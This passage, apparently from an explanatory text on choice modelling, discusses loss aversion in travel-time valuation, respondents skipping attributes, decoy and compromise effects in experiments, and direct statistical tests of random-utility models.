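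De Borger and Fosgerau explain the four values with three numbers: an underlying value of time w, and a degree of loss aversion for time and for money. In their simplest model, a gain counts for less than its underlying value by a factor e^(−η), and a loss counts for more by a factor e^η. They estimate η at 0.50 for time and 0.24 for money, so losing an hour matters about 2.7 times as much as gaining one, and losing a krone about 1.6 times as much as gaining one. The estimate of w works out at 18.6 kroner an hour. For a driver who considers paying for a faster trip, the time is a gain and the money a loss, so an hour is worth

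18.6 × e^(−0.50) / e^(0.24) ≈ 8.9 kroner

For a driver who considers a slower, cheaper trip, both signs flip, and the result is about 39 kroner. Both figures are close to the medians in the table. A model with four unrelated values, one for each type of question, fitted the data hardly any better than the three-number model.

This is stronger evidence of loss aversion than the supermarket records provide, because every driver faced both gains and losses, whatever her tastes. Adding income and many other personal characteristics to the model barely changed the loss-aversion estimates. However, the evidence comes from answers to a questionnaire, and a single survey can't show whether a driver who uses a new, faster road every day for a year comes to regard it as normal. The 18.6 kroner figure also depends on the assumption that gains shrink by the same proportion as losses grow, which De Borger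 and Fosgerau say they cannot verify.

Linearity in the raw attributes fails here. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018) point out in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* that a reference point fixed before the choice is part of a person's preferences. The model with gains and losses is therefore still a random-utility model, even when the usual trip is one of the options.

### Small savings and large ones

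In surveys, people also commonly value a minute more when it is part of a larger saving. In the Danish data, the value of a time change grew roughly as the number of minutes raised to the power 1.43. A saving of 12 minutes was therefore worth about seven times as much as a saving of 3, rather than the four times as much that a constant value of time would imply.

De Borger and Fosgerau attribute this to how people value money. If each additional krone matters less than the one before, people will pay proportionally more for a large saving, even if every minute matters equally to them. Their questions could not separate curvature in the value of money from curvature in the value of time, because one option always took the usual time. Hjorth and Fosgerau (2012), in *Using prospect theory to investigate the low marginal value of travel time*, used a Norwegian internet survey that included questions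 in which both trips were slower than usual, or both faster. They estimated that the value of time was linear on each side of the usual travel time, with a steeper slope for losses, and that the value of money was curved.

Another possibility is that people ignore differences smaller than some threshold. Obermeyer, Treiber and Evangelinos (2014) modelled such thresholds in simulated and real survey answers and found it important to allow for them.

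Which explanation is right matters to transport planners, who value new roads largely by the travel time they save. If planners gave small savings a lower value per minute, one scheme that saves 12 minutes would be worth nearly twice as much as the same scheme split into four that each save 3, though drivers would end up with the same journey. Hjorth and Fosgerau call this illogical. If respondents disregard three minutes on a screen but would notice them on a daily commute, the low value comes from the survey format and planners should ignore it. If the curve for money also holds when people pay for real, a formula that is linear in cost is wrong for forecasting, but transforming cost would fix it.

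### Attributes that respondents skip

A respondent facing six attributes and nine questions may save effort by looking at only two or three. Some researchers ask people afterwards which attributes they ignored. Others infer it from the answers, by assuming that a share s of respondents gives an attribute a weight of exactly zero:

P = s · P(answers if the weight is 0) + (1 − s) · P(answers if the weight is β)

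Here P is the probability of one person's whole series of answers, and the computer estimates s and β together.

Skipping attributes can distort the estimated weights a lot. Suppose 70% of commuters have the weights from the trip example, −0.05 per minute and −0.4 per dollar, and the other 30% ignore price. If the options in each question are fairly close in utility, a logit that gives everyone the same weights will estimate a price weight near the average, −0.28. The implied value of time is then about $10.70 an hour, although the commuters who consider price value it at $7.50. If 30% ignored time instead, the estimated value of time would fall to about $5.25 an hour.

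Whether $10.70 is wrong depends on why people ignored the price. Someone who ignored it because she was tired of the questionnaire would notice a real fare, so the survey overstates what she would pay. But about 6% of the Danish drivers had employers who paid for the trip, so they had good reason to ignore its cost both in the survey and on the road. A price weight of zero is correct for them, and a mixed logit can include it.

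The harder problem is that neglect is difficult to distinguish from a low weight. Suppose nobody ignores the price, but half of respondents have a price weight of −0.1 and half −0.7. If two trips differ only by a dollar, someone in the first half picks the cheaper one 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who never looks at prices. Over nine questions, that is 4.7 cheap choices against 4.5. Telling the two people apart reliably would take about 3,000 answers from each. Because the formula above allows only a weight of zero or β, fitting it would give an estimate that close to half the respondents ignore the price, though none do.

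Estimates of how common skipping is therefore depend on how much the model lets tastes vary among people who don't skip. Larger price differences make the two people easier to tell apart, since at a $4 difference one would choose the cheaper trip 60% of the time and the other 50%. Researchers can also ask respondents whether they ignored the price, but someone who says she did may only mean that it seldom changed her mind.

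Other shortcuts can be mistaken for neglect too. In one, people count the attributes on which each option is best. Leong (2014) applies this rule to seven toll-road surveys from Australia and New Zealand in *Embedding Decision Heuristics in Discrete Choice Models*. Someone who follows it looks at every attribute but doesn't care whether a trip is cheapest by one dollar or ten. With three or more options, the problem is not only the linear formula, because whether a trip is the cheapest depends on the other trips in the question. By contrast, a person who ignores price in every question has an ordinary linear utility with a price weight of zero.

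### Clearly worse options and repeated questions

Besides the eight trade-offs, the Danish survey asked drivers to choose between two trips, one of which was both faster and cheaper. Drivers chose the slower, more expensive trip in 11.5% of the 2,062 answers. That trip has the lower utility whenever the weights on time and cost are negative, so in a linear random-utility model these choices can come only from the random term. Since the two trips differed only in time and cost, that term can represent little besides inattention and error.

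When the better trip was the driver's usual one, 4.3% chose the worse trip, compared with 17% when the worse trip was the usual one. A linear formula can't produce that difference, because it depends only on the gaps in time and cost. Some drivers may have doubted that a faster and cheaper version of their trip existed, which would be a fault of the survey. But 16.3% also chose the worse trip when it took the usual time but cost more, and the better trip was faster at the usual cost. Neither option was their usual trip, so loyalty to that trip can't explain those answers. Loss aversion predicts the overall ranking of the error rates, though not their exact sizes.

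Researchers disagree about what to do with people who fail such a check. Quaife and colleagues cite a review of 112 health surveys published in 2015, in which 46% of those with such a check excluded the respondents who failed it. Excluding them makes the remaining answers less noisy, which inflates all the weights. A forecast based on those weights will be too confident about people who will be just as careless when the choice is real. Haghani and colleagues report similar warnings that removing "irrational" answers can make a survey less representative of real choices.

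Asking respondents the same question twice tests whether their choices are themselves random or only appear random because the researcher can't observe everything that affects them. A respondent's unrecorded tastes and circumstances are the same both times, so if she switches, her choices are at least partly random. Such switching is still compatible with random utility.

Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment in which Luchini and Watson fixed in advance what each option was worth to participants, so there was a right answer. Participants still failed to choose the options that paid them most, and neither clearer descriptions nor real money made them more reliable. Unknown tastes and hypothetical bias therefore can't explain the errors. The most likely cause is that people find it hard to combine several attributes into one total.

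Respondents' earlier answers also predict their later ones. *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* (2026) analyses a Swiss survey about Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground train. Respondents who had just chosen the car or the ordinary train were more likely to choose it again in the next question. Stable tastes would produce much of this, as with the brands in shopping records. Whatever the cause, nine answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from nine people, so a plain logit that treats them as independent will overstate the precision of its estimates.

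Leong also finds evidence that the options in earlier questions affect later choices. A commuter may find a $5 toll expensive after seeing a $3 toll but cheap after seeing an $8 one. This is reference dependence, but the questionnaire supplies the reference point, and real commuters seldom see ten different tolls for the same road in ten minutes.

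## Laboratory experiments on context effects

Laboratory experiments on context effects measure how the other options on offer influence people's choices. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, then offer one group two options and the other group the same two plus a third. Random assignment gives the groups the same tastes on average, so a difference between their choices must come from the third option or from chance.

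Adding a third option can change an original option's relative share, which is its fraction of the choices that go to the original pair, and its absolute share, which is its fraction of all choices. A change in relative share violates the constant ratio rule but not necessarily regularity. A rise in absolute share above its level in the pair violates both.

### Similarity

Amos Tversky tested the constant ratio rule in 1972 by having people choose among college applicants, described by their intelligence and motivation, and among gambles that differed in the chance and size of the prize. An added option drew more choices away from the option it resembled than the rule predicts. When he asked people which of several squares held the most dots, their choices were consistent with the rule.

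The logit can fail even when people only ever compare two options at a time. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, describe a 1992 experiment with three gambles. Gamble A gave a 29% chance of $3, B a 5% chance of $17.50 and C a 9% chance of $9.70. People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time. In a logit the odds multiply, so people should prefer A to C by 59/41 × 72/28, or about 3.7 to 1, which is 79% of the time. They did so only 51% of the time, and paying them their winnings did not change the pattern. Rieskamp and colleagues favour the explanation that B and C offer such similar chances of winning that people look mainly at the prizes, and B's prize is much larger.

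This also happens in choices that don't involve gambles. In a 1971 study by Rumelhart and Greeno, people said which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. A logit implies that if people usually choose A over B and B over C, they choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. The participants' choices broke that rule in 46% of the possible triples.

These results don't rule out random utility in general. People chose gamble A over B 59% of the time, B over C 72% and C over A 49%. These add up to 180%, below the 200% limit for random-utility models. Correlated random terms or varied tastes can also produce Tversky's result, as they do with the red and blue buses. The similarity results are strong evidence against the logit but hardly any against related random-utility models.

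### Attraction

Luce remarked in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, refuted it with a questionnaire. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, with each option described by two numbers. In the beer question, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while its competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. The researchers tried four positions for a third option, the decoy, which was always worse than the target but better than the competitor on one attribute.

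| Decoy | Price | Quality | Target's average gain over all six products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat lower quality | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Much lower quality | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Higher price | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Higher price and lower quality | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

Adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points overall, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. Only 2% of choices went to the decoys. The effect ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions.

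One explanation is that a poor beer stretches the range of quality, so the 20-point gap between the target and its competitor looks smaller. If so, the beer rated 30 should have helped the target more than the one rated 40, but it didn't. Another possibility is that people compare the options two at a time and count the wins, so a decoy gives the target an easy win. Huber and colleagues couldn't decide between these explanations.

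Huber and colleagues also had 93 of the students answer again two weeks later without the decoys, which allowed a comparison of each student's choices with and without a decoy. The target won 311 of 552 choices (56%) with a decoy present and 290 (53%) without one. This effect is much smaller than 9 points and only just reached significance. They suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers, which is plausible because 78% of the answers didn't change.

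Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found larger effects with 372 marketing students. A $1.90 beer got 31% of choices against a better one at $2.80. Its share rose to 43% when the list also included a decoy for it, a beer of the same quality at $2.20, and fell to 19% when the list instead included a decoy for the $2.80 beer. The pattern was similar for cars, where one model's share went from 39% to 62% with its own decoy and to 23% with its rival's. In all four cases, the share of the option the decoy was meant to favor rose, by 8 to 23 percentage points.

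Simonson believed that people who can't settle a trade-off look for a reason to justify their choice, and that an option's superiority to a decoy gives them one. To test this, he told half the students that the class would evaluate their answers and might ask them to explain their choices. The attraction effect was larger in that group. He also fitted a logit with an ordinary linear utility plus an extra term for an option that beats a decoy. He estimated that the extra term multiplied the odds of choosing that option by about 3.2 among the other students and by 5 among those who expected to be evaluated. As with the wine purchases, the extra term depends on the other options on the list, so the model is not a random-utility model.

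### Compromise

Simonson used the same idea to predict that an option is chosen more often when it becomes the middle one. A shopper who doesn't know whether price or quality matters more can defend a compromise between them. Simonson tested this with four televisions, showing some students the three most expensive and others the three cheapest. The picture ratings ranged from 65 for the $146 set to 100 for the $503 set.

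| Television | Share among the three dearest | Share among the three cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| $503 | 26% | not offered |
| $350 | 51% | 43% |
| $299 | 23% | 48% |
| $146 | not offered | 9% |

The $350 set was chosen more than twice as often as the $299 set when it was the middle option, but slightly less often when it was the most expensive. No logit model can produce this reversal. Across five product categories, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the compromise than when it was not, and nine of the eleven differences were significant. Expecting to defend the choice made no difference here, which counts against the theory that predicted it would.

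The television figures are, however, compatible with regularity. If the $350 set wins 51% against two rivals, regularity requires it to win at least 51% against the $299 set alone. Likewise, the $299 set must win at least 48% against the $350 set. These minimum shares add up to 99%, so both can be met. The corresponding sums for Simonson's calculators and mouthwashes are lower still. His figures for these three products therefore break the constant ratio rule by a wide margin, but this test does not rule out random utility.

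In Simonson's battery experiment, students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours and had a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours and had a 4% risk. Some questionnaires also described a 10-hour battery with no risk, and others a 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, but both versions marked this third battery as unavailable. Students chose the 12-hour battery 66% of the time when the third battery was the 10-hour one and 40% of the time when it was the 16-hour one. Both groups had the same two options, so if utilities didn't depend on the other batteries described, the 12-hour battery's share should have been the same in both. The unavailable battery might still have affected students' beliefs about what is normal for batteries, though Simonson tried to prevent this by printing the range of values on the market.

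### Numbers, pictures and real products

In their 2006 review, Rieskamp and colleagues called the attraction effect highly robust. Most of the studies they were referring to used the format of the beer question, with two options and two numbers for each. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) asked whether the effect would also occur in more ordinary choices.

"The Limits of Attraction" (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies. In 19 of them, each with 68 to 681 participants, people chose between things they could taste, see or recognise. A typical question offered a free DVD of *Rocky* or *The Terminator*. Some people were also offered a decoy, *Hercules in New York*, a much worse film with the same star as *The Terminator*. Other people chose between hotel rooms shown in photographs, or tasted cherry and grape drinks, sometimes with a watery grape drink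 as the decoy. None of the 19 studies produced an attraction effect, and the decoy lowered the share of the option it resembled as often as it raised it.

A single failure to find a decoy effect among 68 people is weak evidence against one. If a decoy added nine points, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in ten, and the study with 681 people would miss it about one time in three. Nineteen studies, with equal numbers finding increases and decreases, are much harder to reconcile with a general nine-point effect.

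In further studies, Frederick and colleagues kept the options the same and changed only how they presented one attribute. One study offered a 73% chance of $197 or a 28% chance of $516, and the decoy was a slightly worse version of the riskier gamble. Participants saw the chance of winning either as a number or as the shaded part of a wheel. Another study used smaller prizes, and a third used televisions, with the picture either rated or shown in a photograph.

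| Target | How chance or quality appeared | Share without the decoy | Share with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| | Shaded wheel | about 25% | about 25% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| | Shaded wheel | about 35% | about 35% |
| $350 television | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

The decoy effect appears with numbers but not with pictures. In all three cases in the table, the picture alone, without a decoy, raised the target's share almost to the level it reached with numbers and a decoy. Frederick and colleagues admit that people may not have read the television photographs as equal to the ratings. That can't explain the result for the wheels, because people estimated the chances from the pictures almost exactly. Perhaps 73% against 28% looks like a bigger difference in print than on a wheel, and a decoy can only shrink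 a difference that looks big to begin with.

Frederick and colleagues also tried to repeat some famous results, including one from a small class of business students. In that class, 43% chose a combined print and web subscription over a web subscription, and 72% chose the combination when the list also included a decoy, print alone at the same price. In Frederick and colleagues' online survey of 2,003 people, 25% chose the combination without the decoy and 21% chose it with the decoy. Across their own work, they found a significant attraction effect in four of five comparisons in which every attribute was a number, and in two of five in which a picture or description accompanied the numbers. They found none in the 27 studies in which people could experience at least one attribute directly.

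Yang and Lynn's (2014) experiments also seldom produced the attraction effect with pictures or real objects. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that such studies broke the conditions under which the effect should be expected. For example, people must easily recognise the decoy as worse, and must not already strongly prefer one of the main options. Trendl and colleagues (2021) then designed a study of film choices to meet all those conditions, and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

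### Sizes, layouts and shapes

An explanation based on numerals doesn't account for the attraction effect in frogs, honeybees and slime moulds, which can't read numbers. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) suggests that the effect depends on whether an attribute has a magnitude. Size has a magnitude, as numbers do, because one bottle can look twice as big as another, while hues, film titles, flavours and shapes don't.

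In the main experiment, about 1,500 people in Britain imagined buying olive oil from photographs. The two main options were a full big bottle and a cheaper, full small bottle. Each decoy matched one of them in size and price but contained less oil. The big bottle's share rose from 42.5% to 69.9% when its decoy stood between the two full bottles, and the small bottle's rose from 57.5% to 80.1% when its own decoy did. These percentages leave out the 24 people who chose a decoy. Even if all 24 had been in the same decoy group, the target's share would still have been 67% for the big bottle or 76% for the small one, so this is a large and clear failure of regularity. The effect persisted when price tags were added and when the other full bottle stood between the target and its decoy.

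In experiments on about 6,000 people, using attributes such as colour and shape, Brendl and colleagues found a repulsion effect, the opposite of the attraction effect, in which the decoy hurts the option it resembles. Someone choosing between a blue shirt and a white one may think less of blue shirts after seeing a second, poor blue shirt. This is consistent with random utility if the poor shirt only takes customers from the good blue one, but if more people choose the white shirt than before the poor one was added, regularity fails here too. Frederick and colleagues came close to finding such a failure with the watery grape drink, which cut the proper grape drink's share from 53% to 39%. Even when they counted everyone who chose the watery drink as choosing grape, cherry's gain only just missed significance.

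The magnitude account is incomplete, because the shaded part of a wheel is a magnitude and decoys had no effect there. Brendl and colleagues themselves say that magnitudes are neither necessary nor sufficient. A 2021 review by Spektor and colleagues highlighted three influences on context effects: the layout of the options, the time people take and how concrete the attributes are. Rieskamp and colleagues report that violations of regularity grew in several experiments when people deliberated for longer, which fits poorly with the idea that they are slips of attention.

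Layout matters most in studies where people judge sizes, which are useful to researchers because there is a right answer. In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood (2013) showed people three rectangles at a time and asked which had the largest area. Two were equal, and the third was a slightly smaller copy of one of them. Trueblood measured the attraction effect by comparing two sets of three, each with a decoy for a different rectangle, and had no two-rectangle baseline. Frederick and colleagues report that 49 students made 720 judgements each, and that switching the most effective decoy from one rectangle to the other moved the shares by about 4 points. Between 3% and 4% of choices went to the decoys. Regularity allows a swing as large as the decoys' share, so 4 points is at the limit. This well-known result is therefore good evidence against the constant ratio rule, but practically none against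 random utility.

Later experiments placed the three rectangles in a triangle instead of a row and found that the attraction effect reversed. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, think the rectangles themselves were responsible. Suppose the target is 10 wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. Judged by width and height separately, the decoy is worse than the target but not worse than the competitor, which is narrower. But people are judging area, and the decoy's area is 40, while the other two each have an area of 50. If people compare the rectangles in pairs and count wins, the target and the competitor each beat the decoy once, so the decoy gives neither an advantage over the other.

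Rath and colleagues therefore drew star shapes for which the target beat the decoy easily and the competitor did not. Pairwise tests on 67 students confirmed this asymmetry for the stars and showed a weaker one for the rectangles. When the three options were arranged in a triangle, the stars produced an attraction effect, and the rectangles produced no effect instead of the earlier reversal. They conclude that the effect appears whenever the decoy is truly worse than only one of the options. This fits the rectangle results, but they tested only shapes, so it is unknown whether it also explains the lack of an effect for films.

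### Who gets the ventilator

*Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians* (Heydari, Meyer and Chabris, 2025) reports experiments from 2020 and 2021 that applied the two-number format to a hypothetical decision with higher stakes than choosing a beer. Participants decided which patient would get the only ventilator, and every patient without it would die. Some chose between patients A and B, and others chose among A, B and a third patient.

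| Patient | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Life expectancy after survival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11 years |
| B | 21% | 15 years |
| D (decoy for B) | 16% | 13 years |
| E (makes B the middle option) | 16% | 22 years |

D is worse off than B on both counts, so nobody should give D the ventilator, and hardly anyone did. But compared with a choice between A and B alone, adding D raised B's share from 38% to 48% among laypeople, and from 37% to 45% among 1,256 doctors, nurses and other clinicians at an American health system. Both increases in B's absolute share violate regularity, and professional training didn't eliminate the effect. Many participants said they favoured a policy such as picking the patient with the best chance of survival or the most expected years of life. Any such policy ranks A and B the same way with or without D.

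A second scenario, given only to laypeople, replaced the ventilator with the drug remdesivir and raised each patient's figures by one unit. B's share was 41% without the decoy and 42% with it. Heydari and colleagues can't explain why the decoy made so little difference here, and the result may be due to chance. If the true effect were the same in both scenarios, a gap this wide between them would arise about one time in ten.

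Adding patient E, which only laypeople saw, produced no compromise effect in either scenario. Of the choices that went to A or B, B got 39% without E and 37% with E. This was a test of relative share, the easier kind to pass. E, with 22 years of life expectancy, took about a quarter of all choices, presumably more from people who care about years of life and would otherwise have chosen B. This similarity effect probably worked against any gain B got from being in the middle. Simonson had set his extra televisions at a distance from the others in their attributes to keep this effect small.

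### How much of this contradicts random utility

Two meta-analyses distinguish effects on relative shares from effects on absolute shares. *Where are the context effects?* covers 23 papers with 29,538 observations and finds that attraction, compromise and similarity all robustly change relative shares, but that attraction and compromise raise absolute shares only weakly. *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, an older meta-analysis of attraction studies, reports that the constant ratio rule failed throughout, but that regularity failed only when the decoy was aimed at the higher-quality brand. Decoys for the cheaper brand took customers from the better one but usually did not raise the cheaper brand above its share in the two-option choice. This pattern does not always hold. In a large follow-up experiment, one group of participants reproduced it and another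 reversed it, and among Simonson's students the cheap beer gained slightly more from its decoy than the good one did.

The logit model mispredicts choices in these experiments, and the evidence for this is among the strongest in the field. It comes from studies of different products, in different decades and with different methods. It includes the failed replications, some of which also found that a decoy took share from the option most similar to it. Forecasters can correct much of the error with nested or mixed logit, which are still random-utility models.

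Random utility itself fails under narrower conditions. The clearest failures come from questions in which both attributes are magnitudes, the decoy is plainly worse than one option but not the other, and almost nobody chooses the decoy. In these questions, the decoy raised the target's share by 8 to 10 points in the ventilator studies, 9 on average in the original experiment and more than 20 with the olive oil. Simonson cites attraction effects in gambles that people then played for money, which suggests that careless answers to imaginary questions aren't the only cause. The effect mostly doesn't appear with films, drinks and hotel photographs. One well-run experiment is enough to refute a universal claim, so random utility is false as a general law of choice, but it may still be a good approximation in a shop where people can see and taste what they're buying.

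The linear formula is a bystander in all this, since a curved one would fail in the same way when a decoy arrives.

It is less clear how people differ. *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2017) found a smaller effect in risky choices than earlier work had suggested, with large differences between participants. Castillo's participants also gave more weight to an attribute when the decoy widened its range, the opposite of what Huber and colleagues had proposed for their beers. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that context effects in individuals only sometimes carry over to a group's choice shares, so an average effect of zero could result from a decoy attracting some people and repelling others. It is also unclear how well the figures generalize to other kinds of options, because nearly all the studies in the larger meta-analysis used much the same arrangement of attributes,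 and the leading psychological models disagree about what would happen with other arrangements.

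## Tests of random utility as a whole

The decoy experiments test one consequence of random utility, regularity, on menus designed to violate it. In a more general test, the researcher offers people every subset of a few options and checks whether any random-utility model could have produced all the resulting choice shares together. The test uses no attributes or weights and makes no assumptions about the shape of the noise, so a failure can't be due to a poor linear formula or to the logit.

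Comparing the fit of two models can't settle whether people's choices are consistent with random utility. In 2010 the transport researcher Caspar Chorus proposed a model in which people try to avoid regretting the options they turn down, and it fitted choice data better than a similar logit. Regret depends on the other options, but McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, in *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (2020), found in simulations that the regret model is still consistent with random utility for some values of its parameters. The logit is also a very restrictive random-utility model.

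McCausland and colleagues tested random-utility models as a whole by checking the Block–Marschak inequalities on all 26 subsets of two or more options from a set of five. Satisfying the inequalities means only that some mixture of the 120 possible rankings of the five options could produce the observed choice shares. The result can't be used to predict how often people would choose a sixth option, because that would require the options' attributes and the weights on them.

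### Individuals choosing between lotteries

In 1969 Amos Tversky designed five lotteries to produce circular preferences. Each lottery offered a slightly smaller prize than the one before it, but a larger chance of winning. He expected people to compare two similar lotteries by their prizes and two very different ones by their average payoff. Someone who does this prefers each lottery to the next, but prefers the last to the first because its average payoff is higher.

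A circle like this can be consistent with random utility. Suppose a commuter picks the car over the train, and the train over the bus, more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that she then pick the car over the bus at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity, which every logit satisfies and the choices between celebrities violated, requires that she do so at least as often as she makes the more frequent of the other two choices. A random-utility model can violate even the weak condition. If the commuter ranks the options car–train–bus on a third of mornings, train–bus–car on another third and bus–car–train on the rest, she picks the car over the train, the train over the bus and the bus over the car two times in three.

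Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) made this point about Tversky's work and the studies that followed it. In their own experiment, 18 people chose 20 times from each pair of lotteries like Tversky's. They concluded that data from many experiments designed to produce circular preferences are consistent with people having rankings that vary but are never circular. In 2014, McCausland and Marley reanalysed choices of this kind and found noteworthy evidence against even weak stochastic transitivity for only two of the 18 people. But choices between pairs can reveal only some violations of random utility. They can't test regularity, for instance, because that requires comparing choices from a pair with choices from a larger set.

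McCausland and colleagues closed that gap with an experiment on 141 people, whose median age was 21. Each person made 156 choices, six from every subset of two or more of Tversky's lotteries, and then played one of the chosen lotteries for real money.

They measured the evidence with Bayes factors. They started from a model in which a person's choice probabilities can take any values, and calculated that random utility had about a 6% chance of holding before they saw any data. They then recalculated that chance using the person's choices. The Bayes factor is the new chance divided by the old one, so a rise from 6% to 18% gives a factor of 3, and a fall from 6% to 0.06% gives a factor of 0.01. The factor can't exceed about 17, because the new chance can't exceed 100%, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero. One person's choices can therefore provide overwhelming evidence against random utility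 but only moderate evidence for it.

| Effect of the person's choices on the chance that random utility holds | Participants |
|---|---|
| Multiplied it by 2.7 to 3.5 | 22 |
| Raised it by a smaller factor | 93 |
| Lowered it by a factor of less than 2.7 | 17 |
| Divided it by 2.7 to 20 | 5 |
| Divided it by more than 50 | 4 |

For the last four people, the chance that random utility described their choices ended below 0.1%. For most of the others, 156 choices were too few to decide. The data from all participants together are more informative. McCausland and colleagues compared a model that places no restrictions on anyone's choices with one in which each participant has some probability of satisfying random utility. The second was far better, and the most plausible values for that probability were between 80% and 96%.

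People may change their minds during a long session. One participant switched preference exactly once in each of the ten pairs, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If someone follows one set of rankings before the break and another afterwards, their choices over the whole session look like a mixture of the two, which is consistent with random utility. The four rejections therefore suggest that the menu itself affected the choices.

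The data provide little evidence about the inequalities that random utility requires beyond regularity. Among sets of choice probabilities that satisfy regularity, the chance that these inequalities also hold was about 73% before the experiment and about the same after it.

### Crowds choosing pizzas and paintings

A person who answers 156 similar questions may get bored or remember earlier answers. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, avoided this by asking each person only one question per subject. They surveyed 1,042 Canadians on 32 subjects, including pizzas, paintings, flights, phone plans and which city is furthest north. Each subject had five options, and about 40 people saw each of the 26 subsets of two or more options.

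Averaging over people can't create a violation of random utility or regularity, but it can create a violation of stochastic transitivity. If we replace the commuter's three kinds of morning with three equal groups of commuters, each with one fixed ranking, the majority preferences form a cycle even though no individual commuter's preferences do.

For most of the 32 subjects, the evidence slightly favoured random utility or was close to neutral, but the combined evidence was quite favourable. The results for strong stochastic transitivity varied more, with the data strongly supporting it for some subjects and contradicting it for others, most clearly when people chose how to divide $100 among charities. A single logit model for all subjects cannot describe those choices.

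A further test, the multiplicative inequality, applies to models whose random terms are independent of one another. In such a model, if commuters choose the train over the car half the time and over the bus half the time, they must choose it at least a quarter of the time (½ × ½) when all three are available. This is because the train's utility tends to be higher than average on mornings when it beats the car, which makes it more likely to beat the bus too. The inequality can fail when tastes vary. If half of commuters rank the car first, the train second and the bus last, and the other half have the opposite ranking, commuters choose the train half the time in each pair but never when all three are available.

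McCausland and colleagues found that the multiplicative inequality failed badly for three topics: the northernmost cities, a set of flight itineraries and a set of payoffs. For several others, the evidence moderately supported it. The failures are evidence against every model of the crowd's choices with independent random terms, including the logit and the probit with independent errors, but not against random utility itself.

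These Bayes factors were small partly because the comparison model was a strong competitor. It allowed any choice probabilities but assumed that a person's or a crowd's choices from different subsets tend to be related, much as they are under random utility. For 31 of the 32 subjects, the data favoured the version with the strongest form of this assumption.

### KitKat, M&M's and Fruit Snacks

Pooling many people's choices and treating them as one person's can make ordinary differences in taste look like inconsistency. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows this with an experiment by John Clithero in which 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. In that experiment, 84% chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks.

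In a logit, the odds multiply, so people should choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks 88% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 84%. One explanation for the shortfall is that people find chocolate and fruit sweets hard to compare, so they choose between them almost at random despite valuing KitKat much more. Several recent models include a measure of comparison difficulty to account for this. But the following mix of people produces the same three percentages, even though each person has a fixed ranking and never makes a mistake.

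| Ranking, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

KitKat ranks above M&M's in every row except the third, so 84% of people prefer it to M&M's. About two in five people like fruit sweets best, which keeps KitKat's lead over Fruit Snacks small.

The two explanations have different implications for welfare. If people find the comparison hard, many who took Fruit Snacks made a mistake and clearer information might help them, whereas if tastes differ, they got what they wanted. A second task in Clithero's data, in which people said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar, helps to decide between the explanations. For 26 of the 31 people, the answer about M&M's was the same all ten times, and so was the answer about Fruit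 Snacks. Nine of the 26 always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six had the opposite order, so tastes in this group were stable and polarised.

Of the 680 possible trios of snacks, 41.8% broke strong stochastic transitivity. Si counts every shortfall, however small, and with 31 people some of these are due to chance. No trio contradicted the model once it allowed each person a separate scale of values, nor did any group of four or five snacks. About two thirds of all conceivable sets of three percentages would pass the test for three options, but random percentages would be very unlikely to pass it for all 680 trios. Si found nearly the same in a much larger data set, in which people judged which of two distorted pictures looked more like the original. About 30% of trios broke strong stochastic transitivity when Si treated the answers as one person's, and 0.1% contradicted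 the model that allowed people to differ.

Differences between people can't explain every pattern of choices. If A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 90% of the time and A beat C only 60% of the time, no mixture of rankings would fit. The shares for A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to 220%, above the 200% limit for random utility. One person who finds A and C hard to compare could produce those numbers. Differing tastes, in turn, can produce cycles that difficulty of comparison alone can't. In one such cycle, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's and Reese's beat M&M's, each 58% of the time.

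This gives the linear model limited support. A single logit for everybody gets the snack shares badly wrong, but a mixed logit has a good chance of getting them right if it has enough attributes to represent the rankings.

### When looking at the options takes effort

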